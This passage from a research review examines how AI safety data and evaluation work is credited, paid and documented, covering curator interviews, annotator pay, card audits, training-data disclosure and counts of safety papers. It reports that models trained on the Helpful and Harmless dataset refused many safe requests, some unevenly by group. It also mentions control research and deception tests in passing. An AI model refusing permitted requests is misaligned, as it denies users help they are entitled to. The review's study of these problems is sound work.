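Several participants also described problems with upkeep. Some datasets consist of links to images or posts, which disappear as websites change or close. Curators then have to find replacements that keep the dataset balanced. One participant said that no university or company wants to keep spending millions a year to maintain a dataset. Curators also struggled to find out who was using their work, since a citation might come from someone who had used the data or from someone who had only borrowed an idea from the paper. This leaves curators with little evidence to show that upkeep is worth funding.

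But the participant who spoke about maintenance budgets also had trouble finding medical experts to label X-rays and other scans, even at $75 or $100 an hour, and more citations for the finished dataset would not have made those experts easier to find.

All 30 participants had built at least one dataset, so the interviews cannot show how many people decided against building one. The participants' experience shows that some researchers do this work even though they believe it earns too little credit. One participant said it falls to people with a strong sense of justice. A field that depends on such people will lose the work when they burn out or take other jobs.

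People who share scientific data make similar complaints. *Healthsheet* (2022) reports interviews about a form for documenting health datasets. One participant said "we don't have good incentives in place right now" for crediting people who fill in such forms, and another thought publications count for more than sharing data. According to *Why it takes a village to manage and share data* (2021), people may open a dataset far more often than the paper that announces it, but the authors still get their credit from the paper.

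*Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021), a survey of software-engineering researchers, gives a more positive picture. It asked 76 people who had published data papers, which mainly describe a dataset, why they wrote them. Most considered such papers a worthwhile contribution and expected their community to appreciate them. People who have published data papers are more likely than others to think well of them, and these respondents had usually collected the data for another project, so the paper may have taken little extra work. Still, their answers suggest that credit for data varies between fields and that a recognised type of paper can help, though it would help less with maintaining datasets.

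University programmers have faced a related problem. In 2012 a group in Britain began using the title "research software engineer" for people who combine programming with an understanding of research. Universities had often employed them as postdoctoral researchers on short contracts and judged them by their papers, although much of what they produced was code. Some universities have since set up central engineering groups whose staff move between projects. This arrangement resembles Holmström and Milgrom's separate job descriptions. These posts do not necessarily offer the same pay or promotion as a research career.

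### The people who label safety data

Most annotators, the people who label data or compare a model's answers, cannot expect academic credit, but their work shapes how chat models behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators choose the better of two answers, and developers train the model to produce answers more like the chosen ones. These choices are preference data, and when they concern harmful requests, they are also safety data.

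*Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic recruited annotators for an early preference dataset in 2022, mainly Americans hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It later added workers from the freelance site Upwork. More than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) adds that Anthropic chose people for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for how often they agreed with one another. The company hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good value as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one. Google DeepMind asked its annotators narrower questions, such as whether an answer broke a rule against offering financial advice.

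More recently, Anthropic has used outside platforms that hire and manage the workers. *Decoding Alignment* notes that these workers' tasks include trying to make models misbehave to find safety weaknesses. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that investigates multinational companies, reports that data workers also check whether chatbots already in use give harmful answers, such as instructions for violence or self-harm. Some safety evaluation is therefore contract work and won't appear in counts of researchers or papers.

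Reported pay for data workers varies widely. A January 2023 TIME investigation, cited in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), found that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. Anthropic told AFP (2025) that it requires data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour. *InterMT* (2025), which presents a preference dataset from Peking University, reports paying 30 full-time annotators an estimated $8.56 to $10.23 an hour, compared with Beijing's minimum wage of $3.66. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), one of the two suppliers paid active annotators at least their local minimum wage and let them appeal against bad reviews. Living costs differ between these places, and all of these accounts except TIME's come from the employers themselves.

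Studies based on workers' own accounts are generally bleaker. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the labour-rights organisation Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and describes severe psychological and economic harm. Its sample mixes people who train AI models with people who moderate social media. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. In the United States, the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15, and found that the workers were employed through complex chains of contractors.

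*Locating Risk* (2025) reports interviews with 23 designers in universities and companies who give online workers tasks meant to make AI more responsible. Some of these tasks may involve distressing material. The designers had no standard procedure for warning workers about risks to their well-being and needed more support in doing so. Prestige is unlikely to be the only reason, since a designer who wants to warn workers still has to know which risks to mention and how.

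Some data workers have gained recognition as authors, though for researching their work rather than for labelling data. Members of the African Content Moderators Union co-wrote *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025), a study of conditions in their own industry.

GIZ (2026), the German development agency, calls data labour "indispensable yet systematically undervalued". This fairly describes many of these jobs, but "undervalued" here mostly means badly paid and insecure. The critics object to how scientists choose their work, a choice that a labeller in Nairobi does not have. The two problems may be connected if researchers who don't value data set aside too little money for it, but secrecy makes this hard to check. One curator interviewed by Zhao and colleagues could not get exact pay figures from a supplier because they were confidential.

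Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether poor conditions lead to worse safety data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that companies keep the data collection process closed, so outsiders cannot compare a model's behaviour with the instructions its annotators received. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that systems for collecting data favour speed and scale, which weakens people's own interest in the task and lowers quality, but they do not measure this effect.

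### Applying the interviews to AI safety

Sambasivan and colleagues used purposive and snowball sampling, recruiting people with relevant experience partly through professional networks and personal contacts, and finding others through earlier participants. This works well for learning how a problem develops but poorly for measuring how common it is. In a random sample of 53, a figure of 92% would have implied a true share of roughly 82% to 97%, but this sample was not random, and people who had struggled with data may have been more willing to talk about it. Zhao and colleagues recruited similarly and say that their participants came disproportionately from North America and Europe.

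Both studies also depend on what people said about themselves. Someone whose project failed may blame the field's incentives rather than their own mistake. Merton's Nobel laureates had no such reason to complain. Plantin and Engdahl could visit workplaces and compare what people said with what they did, but the pandemic prevented Sambasivan's team from doing so.

The projects differ from most safety research. None of the 53 interviews concerned a team testing the most advanced AI models, and all took place before ChatGPT was released. Moving cameras and dirty lenses have no close equivalent in a test of a chatbot's refusals, although a software update can break an evaluation in much the same way. Most safety benchmarks also don't rely on data collected by overworked nurses between patients. Conflicting rewards affected eight of the 14 people in the African group but only two of the 16 in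 the American group, whose work environment is probably closer to that of a typical safety researcher.

The finding about late discovery of faults applies best to AI safety. A safety benchmark with wrong labels will still produce a score, just as the poaching model still produced predictions. The patrollers knew the forest well enough to see that those predictions were wrong. Users of a safety benchmark may have nobody with comparable knowledge, particularly if the test concerns something models have not yet done outside a laboratory. A fault could then go unnoticed for longer than the two or three years some of these practitioners reported.

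The comments about credit probably apply best to doctoral students and others who need to publish. Many of them trained in the same discipline as the dataset curators and submit to the same conferences. The comments apply less well to engineers at AISI or to company researchers.

Measuring how common the problem is would require a sample from across the field, including people who do no data work. Interviews with hiring managers in AI safety cover what employers want, but not what researchers turned down. The most useful people to interview would be those who considered maintaining a benchmark but wrote a method paper instead. Neither Sambasivan's team nor Zhao's set out to find them.

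## Audits of how datasets are documented

Records like the fish-farming team's notes usually stay inside a project, but some teams publish them with the data. Researchers can collect these published records and count what is missing. Such audits cover far more projects than interviews can, but only include what people chose to publish.

### What documentation asks for

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no standard equivalent for data. Their datasheet consists of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, which uses suit it, how others can get it and who maintains it.

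Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset creators read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they notice problems while they can still change the plan. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also didn't want software to fill in the answers, because the questions are partly meant to make creators think.

Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, apply the same idea to language data. They include facts about the people involved, such as the labellers' native language, which may affect what they find offensive. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, describe a trained model, including its intended uses, test results and limitations. Many public models have no paper, so the card may be the only place to learn what data they were trained on.

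The datasheet below describes an imaginary dataset for teaching a chat model to refuse harmful requests.

| Part of the datasheet | Entry | Mistake a user could make without it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | A university group made the dataset to teach a small model to refuse to help with crime. | Expecting it to cover self-harm or privacy |
| Composition | It has 5,000 English requests, each with a preferred answer. Of these requests, 4,600 are harmful and 400 are harmless. | Training on it alone, which could teach a model to refuse nearly everything |
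| Collection | Thirty contractors wrote the requests in March 2025. An older chat model wrote the answers. | Passing on the older model's errors and stock phrases |
| Cleaning and labelling | One person labelled each request as harmful or harmless. A second person checked 500 and disagreed about 60. The team deleted every request containing a slur. | Trusting the labels too much, or assuming that the data covers racist abuse |
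| Uses | It is unsuitable for testing, because 200 requests also appear in a public benchmark. | Reporting a high benchmark score for a model that has already seen some of the questions |
| Distribution | It is free for research. The older model's terms forbid using its answers to build a rival product. | Breaking those terms |
| Maintenance | A doctoral student will correct errors until June 2027. Version 2 changed 90 labels. | Comparing results from different versions as if the data were the same |

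A careful user could work out some of this from the files, for example by counting the harmless requests. But the files would not show the 12% disagreement rate or the deleted requests, and the student who remembers them may have left. A datasheet does not prove that its entries are true, and Gebru and colleagues did not intend it to.

### Counts of dataset and model cards

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, offers a template for a dataset card, a short document similar to a datasheet. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a card with anything in it, and another 6,578 had an empty card file.

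The team judged completeness with software that searched each card for the exact titles of the template's five sections and checked whether any text followed them. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. This method measures use of the template better than quality, because it misses information under unusual headings and counts vague sections as complete.

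Datasets with cards accounted for 95.0% of downloads, so the 30.9% figure exaggerates how often users lack documentation. A more serious gap is that the section on social effects, biases and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the text in the 100 most popular cards.

Model cards had a similar gap. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used keywords to identify the sections in 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face. In October 2022, these cards covered about 43% of the models on the site and 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Even among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, only 39% had cards that described limitations.

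Neither audit checked whether the cards were correct. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of training data, did check one item, the licence, which sets out what users may do with a dataset. In 2023 it traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50% on popular hosting sites. A wrong licence can do more harm than a missing one, because a user who sees a licence listed has no reason to look further.

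More recent counts also find large gaps in documentation. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared datasets in four collections and found very few with more than half of the information it looked for. In two of the collections, OpenML and UCI, nobody had updated any of the sampled datasets or their documentation since the start of 2021. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found information about datasets for 39.35% of about 98,000 models.

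These studies are hard to compare over time because they sample and count differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90% of 100 model cards covered evaluation metrics, while Liang and colleagues' figure for evaluation sections was 15.4%. Some of the difference may be real improvement, but much of it probably comes from which cards each team chose and what it counted as coverage.

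### What companies disclose about training data

The most widely used models come from companies, which usually publish much less about data than about performance. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of information about their main models. Two researchers scored each point separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest the results.

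Five of the points concern the training data itself, such as its size, languages and subject matter. Companies averaged 15% on these, and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored zero. Companies averaged 31% on the 12 points about how they acquired their data. IBM got full marks in both groups and was the only company to disclose its licensed sources.

The average score for all 100 points fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two averages are hard to compare because 55 of the points were new and only nine had stayed the same. The low scores on data are therefore better evidence than the fall in the average.

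According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable releases of openly downloadable models came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

Some governments now require disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data in 12 categories. According to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026), the law also covers companies that fine-tune or substantially modify a model.

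Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that early summaries have been vague. OpenAI lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. An author could not tell from this list whether the company had used a particular book. Orr doubts that more detail would be enough, because a list of contents doesn't explain why developers included them. Documentation written afterwards also makes improvised decisions look orderly, much as the archive Plantin studied hid its cleaning work from users. Gebru and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking dataset creators to answer each group of questions at the relevant stage of the work.

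### Documentation of safety data

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, released in 2022, contains pairs of answers, each labeled with the one an annotator preferred. By the time Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited it in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, more than 1,000 papers had cited it and developers had trained more than 200 models on it. For the harmless portion, annotators tried to provoke bad answers and then picked the more harmful of two answers. Anthropic left harm undefined because it wanted varied results.

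The auditors read about 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred answers in that portion, with one person judging each. They considered 11.8% acceptable because the model refused or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, though less so than the rejected answers.

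The annotators may still have chosen correctly despite these figures, because they were comparing answers, and a model can learn something from which of two bad answers is worse. The problem arises when developers treat the preferred answers as good examples. One common training recipe does this by first training the model to imitate the preferred answers, and only then training it on the comparisons.

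Chehbouni and colleagues used that recipe on three small, older models. After training on the whole dataset, the models refused 44% to 63% of unsafe requests, compared with less than 2% after training on the helpful portion alone. But they also refused 16% to 34% of safe requests. One model, GPT-2, refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people.

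The team identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, the method that performed poorly in SORRY-Bench. An answer such as "I'm sorry, I don't understand" could count as a refusal, so some of these rates may include confused answers. Those answers would still be a fault, and the dataset gave the models many examples to copy.

Better documentation might have warned users about the nonsense answers, but researchers do not always take documented limitations into account. Anthropic had described a possible trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as a limitation of the dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cited the work. Half treated the trade-off as a drawback of safety in general, rather than as a possible result of poor data or crude objectives.

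Developers may also remove harmful text from pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, searched 55 technical reports for descriptions of this filtering. They found eight approaches, including lists of banned websites and classifiers that detect toxic language. For ten models, they found no mention of such filtering. Two of these, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of other groups' models, so their developers had no pretraining data to filter. The developers of the other eight may have filtered their data without reporting it.

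Stranisci and Hardmeier also report that some developers documented their filtering in full after datasheets and model cards appeared, but that more recent reports follow the templates and give very little information. The passage they quote from Google's report on its Gemma model mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without further detail. The missing detail matters because different classifiers flag different text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, one classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged.

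### Why documentation is thin

If low credit causes thin documentation, people should document more when they expect recognition. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* provides some evidence of this, finding dataset information for 64.93% of models that refer to a paper, compared with 39.35% of all models. But someone who has written a paper can also quickly copy a description from it, so convenience may explain the difference as much as credit does.

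Credit explains less well why people fill in some parts of a card and not others. Far more developers describe training than limitations, though doing so brings no obvious extra recognition. A study of Hugging Face users found that the limitations and uses sections were the hardest to write. Developers may also be reluctant to advertise faults.

The Helpful and Harmless dataset earned its creators far more citations than most papers receive, yet users could not learn from its documentation how many of the preferred answers were broken. This fits the idea that researchers get credit for releasing a dataset, whatever its condition. It also suggests that more credit for datasets would not by itself improve their documentation.

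Legal risk has influenced dataset documentation from the start. When Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these were grouped together, so the researchers spread them through the datasheet. On a lawyer's advice, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. The legal risk has since grown. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and Wan and colleagues name such lawsuits as a reason for companies to say little about training data.

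Competition also gives companies a reason not to disclose details about their datasets. xAI argues that California's disclosure law forces it to give up trade secrets. A federal court rejected its challenge in March 2026, and Orr reports that the company is appealing.

Legal risk and trade secrecy are much better explanations than low academic credit for why large AI companies disclose so little about their data. But IBM faces the same copyright law and competes in the same industry, and it disclosed nearly everything the index covers. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends a great deal on what a company chooses to do. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know where a product's data came from before they buy it. Lawsuits and trade secrets are probably not the main reason thousands of small public datasets have no card.

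For those datasets, the time it takes to write a card may matter more, though it seems modest. For Liang and colleagues' study, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each took about 40 minutes and came to nearly 600 words. At that rate, writing cards for all the models that lacked one in October 2022 would have taken one person about 14 years of full-time work, which is feasible for a company but far too much for a volunteer. A dataset card may take much longer if its author has to find out how people collected the data, and some facts are lost if nobody recorded them at the time.

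Better tools can help with documentation. Only 2.0% of the model cards in Liang and colleagues' audit had a section on environmental impact, but software had written about 85% of those sections while building the models. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) presents a system that generates whole model and data cards. It could count the languages in a dataset, but it could not report that two labellers had disagreed unless someone had kept their answers. Generating cards automatically also removes the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted.

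A template alone achieves less, as the 6,578 empty dataset cards show. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*, a dataset "may" have a card, so creators can leave it out, whereas NeurIPS has required machine-readable metadata with submitted datasets. A common standard has been slow to develop. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) uses a dataset template from a proposed standard that was still an early draft in September 2025, seven years after the first datasheets.

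People may also skip documentation because they doubt that anyone reads it. To test whether cards affect use, Liang and colleagues compared downloads of the 42 newly documented models with those of 92 similar models, for three weeks before and after the cards appeared. Adding a card was associated with a moderate rise in weekly downloads, so users seem to notice cards, or at least to find documented models more easily. But the papers that cited Helpful and Harmless suggest that users may not heed the warnings.

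### Records that outsiders cannot see

A company can keep good records without publishing them. In 2024 the Foundation Model Transparency Index began asking companies to submit reports, having previously relied on public material. On average, each company released new information on 16.6 of the 100 points. For three developers, this information accounted for about half of their score. Companies may have gathered some of it only when asked, but much of it must already have existed internally.

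Gebru and colleagues found that many product teams had sophisticated systems for managing datasets and recording compliance. Contractors may also keep records, such as those AILuminate required of its suppliers. A count of public dataset cards would miss these systems and records, and would give a careful company the same score as a careless one if both published nothing.

Whether dataset records are public matters for safety. If a model unexpectedly refuses some requests, an engineer with good internal records can trace the behaviour to a batch of labels and correct it. An outside researcher without those records can only guess at the cause. But private records can also be poor, as the medical robotics team in Sambasivan and colleagues' study discovered.

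An auditor with access to a company could pick a hundred training examples at random and ask the developer to show where each came from, who labelled it and why it passed the filters. The auditor could learn more from this than from another count of public cards.

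## Counts of what AI safety researchers publish

To estimate how many researchers work on data or evaluation, several groups have collected AI safety papers, sorted them by topic and counted them. If critics are right that the field neglects this work, papers on it should be scarce. The published figures for evaluation's share range from 2% to about a quarter, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the groups gathered and sorted papers.

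### Papers at three conferences

The AI Safety Research Tracker, released in 2026, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences. Its makers used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers, based on their titles and abstracts, into four classes: AI safety; general capabilities; ethics and fairness; and truthfulness, reliability and explainability.

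The model found 2,328 safety papers. They made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. About nine in ten date from 2024 or later, so the totals mostly describe recent work. The model then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) | 457 | 20% |
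| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models on work that people struggle to judge) | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations (testing for abilities such as hacking) | 55 | 2% |
| Ten other topics | 212 | 9% |

Interpretability papers outnumber dangerous-capability evaluations by twelve to one. This supports the critics less strongly than it seems to, because dangerous-capability evaluations, which make up 2% of papers, are only one kind of evaluation. Red-teaming also tests what a model tends to do, and including it raises the share to 15%. Other evaluation papers are probably counted under further headings, since the model that sorted the papers had to choose one heading for each. SORRY-Bench, for example, could reasonably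 go under red-teaming, safeguards or alignment training.

The tracker also covers only accepted papers, so it can't be used to tell whether researchers rarely write evaluation papers or write plenty that reviewers reject. The first could be a sign that researchers avoid the work, while the second would mean that the work gets too little credit.

Most of the growth came from outside the dedicated safety organisations. The tracker's makers searched the papers for links to a list of such organisations and their funders, and found them in five of nine papers from 2019 and 150 of 954 from 2026. The tracker is therefore a better guide to what university researchers publish than to what safety institutes do. In one way this makes it more relevant to the critics' claim, because university researchers depend most on conference papers.

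### The missing datasets track

The tracker's makers say it contains main-conference papers. Many evaluation papers go to NeurIPS's separate datasets track instead, and judging by its totals, the tracker appears to omit them.

The tracker's totals seem to exclude the datasets track, judging by a comparison with *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI safety research deals with harm to Black people, which counted papers at ten conferences. For ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together, the two projects have identical totals in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and differ by one paper in 2024. *Whose Safety?* counts 5,286 NeurIPS papers for 2025, four fewer than the main track alone accepted according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The tracker's total for 2025 is slightly lower than the total in *Whose Safety?*, so it is too low to include the datasets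 track. The exception is 2021, when the tracker has 298 more papers than *Whose Safety?*. Some of those may come from the datasets track, but the tracker found only 31 safety papers that year.

The NeurIPS datasets track may have accepted about 30 safety papers in 2025, nearly all of them on data or evaluation. This rough estimate starts from the 1,995 submissions that NeurIPS reports for the track. It assumes that the track accepted about a quarter of them, or some 490 papers, as the main track did, and that safety was as common among those papers as among the tracker's other papers from that year. Thirty papers would be more than half the number of dangerous-capability evaluations the tracker found in eight years, which was 55.

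The omission could therefore badly distort the counts for small categories while hardly affecting those for large ones. Even with a hundred more evaluation papers, interpretability would have about four times as many, so the order of the categories would not reverse.

### Three counts with other boundaries

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its sample is 80 safety papers from January 2022 to July 2024, found on the companies' websites and by searching for preprints with certain words in the title. Nine of these (11%) were about safety evaluations, compared with 31 on improving human feedback and 19 on interpretability.

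The search missed some of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers because their titles lacked the search terms. More importantly for evaluation, it covered only papers. Companies report many of their test results in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models, so the count of nine papers is a poor measure of how much testing they do.

Delaney and colleagues also considered what reasons companies have to do each kind of research. They identified three areas that may progress slowly without outside money. Evaluation was not one of them, since companies need test results to satisfy regulators and reassure the public. But they worried that companies might design tests that are easy to pass, and that outside testers might do the same to win the companies' business. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and philanthropists should pay for evaluations, however many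 the companies produce. A count of papers by topic would not detect this shortage of independent work.

In a larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They kept 1,178 on safety and reliability (795 with university authors and 383 with company authors) and had a language model sort them into eight categories. One category was testing and evaluation, which they defined broadly enough to include performance benchmarks and audits.

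Researchers found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing and evaluation. These two categories also account for much of the companies' lead over universities in citations. The critics would predict neither finding. But the findings don't show that testing brings high credit everywhere, because papers from famous companies may attract citations whatever their subject.

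Strauss and colleagues point to a different gap, in research on how models behave in use. Using language models, they estimated that only 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt substantively with this topic. High-stakes areas such as medicine, finance and misinformation were addressed in 4% of the company papers on generative AI and 6% of the university ones. They argue that companies have commercial reasons not to publicise such problems, and that outsiders lack the data to study them. Those explanations have little to do with the prestige of evaluation.

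The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) covers preprints, forum posts and other public work from the year to November 2025. Its compilers gathered more than 3,000 links and sorted the roughly 800 they kept into about 70 research agendas. The evaluation section lists 183 papers under 12 agendas, including 57 on red-teaming, 34 on general tests of capabilities and tendencies, and 13 on tests for deception. The review's *Methodology* calls evaluation "so massive it gets a top-level section". The section on looking inside models, most of it interpretability, is slightly larger, with about 200 entries.

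| Count | Papers covered | Safety papers | Categories | Evaluation | Data work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Research Tracker | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 17 | 55 (2%), or 341 (15%) with red-teaming | No category |
| Delaney and colleagues | Three companies, January 2022–July 2024 | 80 | 11 | 9 (11%) | No category |
| Strauss and colleagues | Five companies and six universities, January 2020–March 2025 | 1,178 | 8 | A main focus of company research | No category |
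| *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* | Papers and posts, November 2024–November 2025 | About 800 links | About 70 | 183 (about 23%) | 24 (about 3%) |

The percentages for the *Shallow Review* are approximate because it can list the same paper under more than one agenda.

Whether red-teaming counts as evaluation explains part of the difference between the tracker and the *Shallow Review*. If both include it, evaluation's share is 15% in the tracker and 23% in the *Shallow Review*. If both leave it out, the shares are 2% and about 16%. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the tracker's other headings, and part from where safety researchers publish.

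Control research shows how much the place of publication can matter. It develops ways to limit the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developers. The tracker found nine control papers in eight years, while the *Shallow Review* lists 22 entries for a single year. Control research mostly develops new methods, and Google DeepMind and staff at AISI have endorsed it, yet it is almost absent from the conferences. The absence of dangerous-capability evaluations there is therefore weak evidence that the safety field looks down on them.

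Evaluation is a small part of safety research at the main conferences, but a large part of what safety researchers post elsewhere and of what companies publish. The counts therefore do not support a general claim that researchers neglect evaluation.

### How much evaluation experts want

Whether evaluation's share of publications is too small depends on how much evaluation work the field needs, and expert surveys are one of the few ways to judge that.

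*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on the reliability and security of AI. Respondents rated two statements about each area on a scale of one to five: that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Each area's score, out of 25, was the product of its two average ratings.

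Six of the ten highest-scoring areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Testing whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second, and testing for deception and scheming came third. Interpretability, the tracker's largest topic, ranked lower. Checking and applying interpretability methods came 13th, and work on the features and circuits inside models came 60th of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank. O'Brien and colleagues note that a 2023 survey also found dangerous-capability evaluations among the most promising directions.

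Together with the tracker, these rankings are the best evidence in any of the counts that the field had too little evaluation of this kind, but they have serious weaknesses. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and each rated the areas they knew best. Three people rated the weapons tests, and four rated the deception tests. These raters may well have worked on such tests themselves, but nobody could check because the survey was anonymous. The survey also closed in March 2025, before most of the evaluation papers in the *Shallow Review* appeared.

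The results on how to evaluate well are more reliable because 14 to 16 people rated each of these areas. Evaluation methods and metrics ranked 14th, and the raters agreed unusually closely. Work to make evaluations robust, for example against test questions that have leaked into training data, ranked 25th. Experts therefore wanted better evaluations as well as more of them, but counting papers can only help track their number.

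Of the 31 respondents who favoured work on dangerous capabilities, five attributed the shortage mainly to a lack of funding for top talent. Low prestige might partly explain the lack of funding, but no respondent said so in the published comments.

### Data curation without a category

None of the tracker's 17 topics is for data work. The topic counts add up to all 2,328 papers, so the model put every data paper under another topic. A paper presenting a new set of preferred answers, for instance, would probably count as alignment training.

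The tracker may lack a data heading simply because of how people think about safety research. Its topics mostly name a goal or a danger, while "data work" names a type of contribution, and one paper can easily belong to both. As a result, though, the tracker can't show whether data papers are rare.

Categories can also affect which papers are counted. Strauss and colleagues first kept only papers with at least one of 23 terms in the title or abstract, including "bias", "evaluation" and "benchmarking". None of the terms refers to datasets, labels or annotation. Many studies of labelling errors would still pass this filter because they mention evaluation, but papers about evaluation were more likely to pass.

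They did run one search close to dataset documentation, looking for mentions of model cards, data cards, audits and certain standards in all the generative-AI papers. After dividing each paper among its authors' institutions, they counted the equivalent of 15 university papers and seven company papers, less than 0.5% of the total. The search terms did not include "datasheet", so the true number is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher to be a substantial share.

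Only the *Shallow Review* has a section for data, which its compilers added in 2025. It contains 24 entries, about one for every eight in the evaluation section:

- eight on using AI-generated data for alignment
- five on the quality of human preference data
- four on filtering harmful material out of pretraining data
- four on how stories about AI in the training data affect a model's behaviour
- three on defending against data that someone has deliberately poisoned

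Many of the 24 entries are experiments on how a certain kind of data affects a model, and some are clearly method papers. Carefully applying a known filter to a new collection may not lead to a paper at all. The count could therefore overstate how much credit ordinary curation earns and understate how much curation people do.

The supply of new safety datasets looks healthy, although counts of papers give a different impression. At least 144 open datasets exist for testing or improving the safety of language models, but few are in languages other than English, and few contain requests from real use. Developers' release reports and the popular benchmarks use only a small fraction of them.

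Expert opinion is little help here. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, tools for auditing and filtering data ranked 38th, based on four people's ratings. If one of them had rated the area one point higher on both questions, it would have tied for about 21st place, while one point lower on both would have put it at about 50th. The area concerned tools for very large datasets, and the survey did not cover collecting or labelling data by hand.

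The counts suggest that papers about data are few, but the evidence comes mainly from one section of one review. A better count would take little work, because the tracker's code and full list of papers are public. Someone could have a model read the 2,328 abstracts again and record whether each paper's main contribution is a method, a dataset, a benchmark or a piece of software.

### Engineering leaves few papers

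Even that count would miss most research engineering. Inspect could appear at most once, no matter how many laboratories depend on it, and the correction to StrongREJECT's judge would not appear at all.

The *Shallow Review* is the broadest of the four counts, but its *Methodology* acknowledges that it mostly captures "things you can write a paper on already". It focuses on papers and blog posts and largely omits code repositories. The other three counts have no category for software. By these counts, an organisation that moved half its staff from writing papers to maintaining tools would appear to have become less productive.

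The expert survey's 105 areas also omit the shared software for running evaluations and the upkeep of existing benchmarks. Yet when O'Brien and colleagues invited written comments on evaluation methods, several respondents brought up tools unprompted, describing a large and urgent need for better automation. The survey gave them no way to rank that need against others. Its funding question would also suit upkeep badly, since it was about what two years of money could achieve.

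Low paper counts are not evidence that engineers are scarce in AI safety. Records from code repositories would be more informative, such as how long reported bugs stay open and how many people fix them.

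## Which safety benchmarks get cited, and whether their code works

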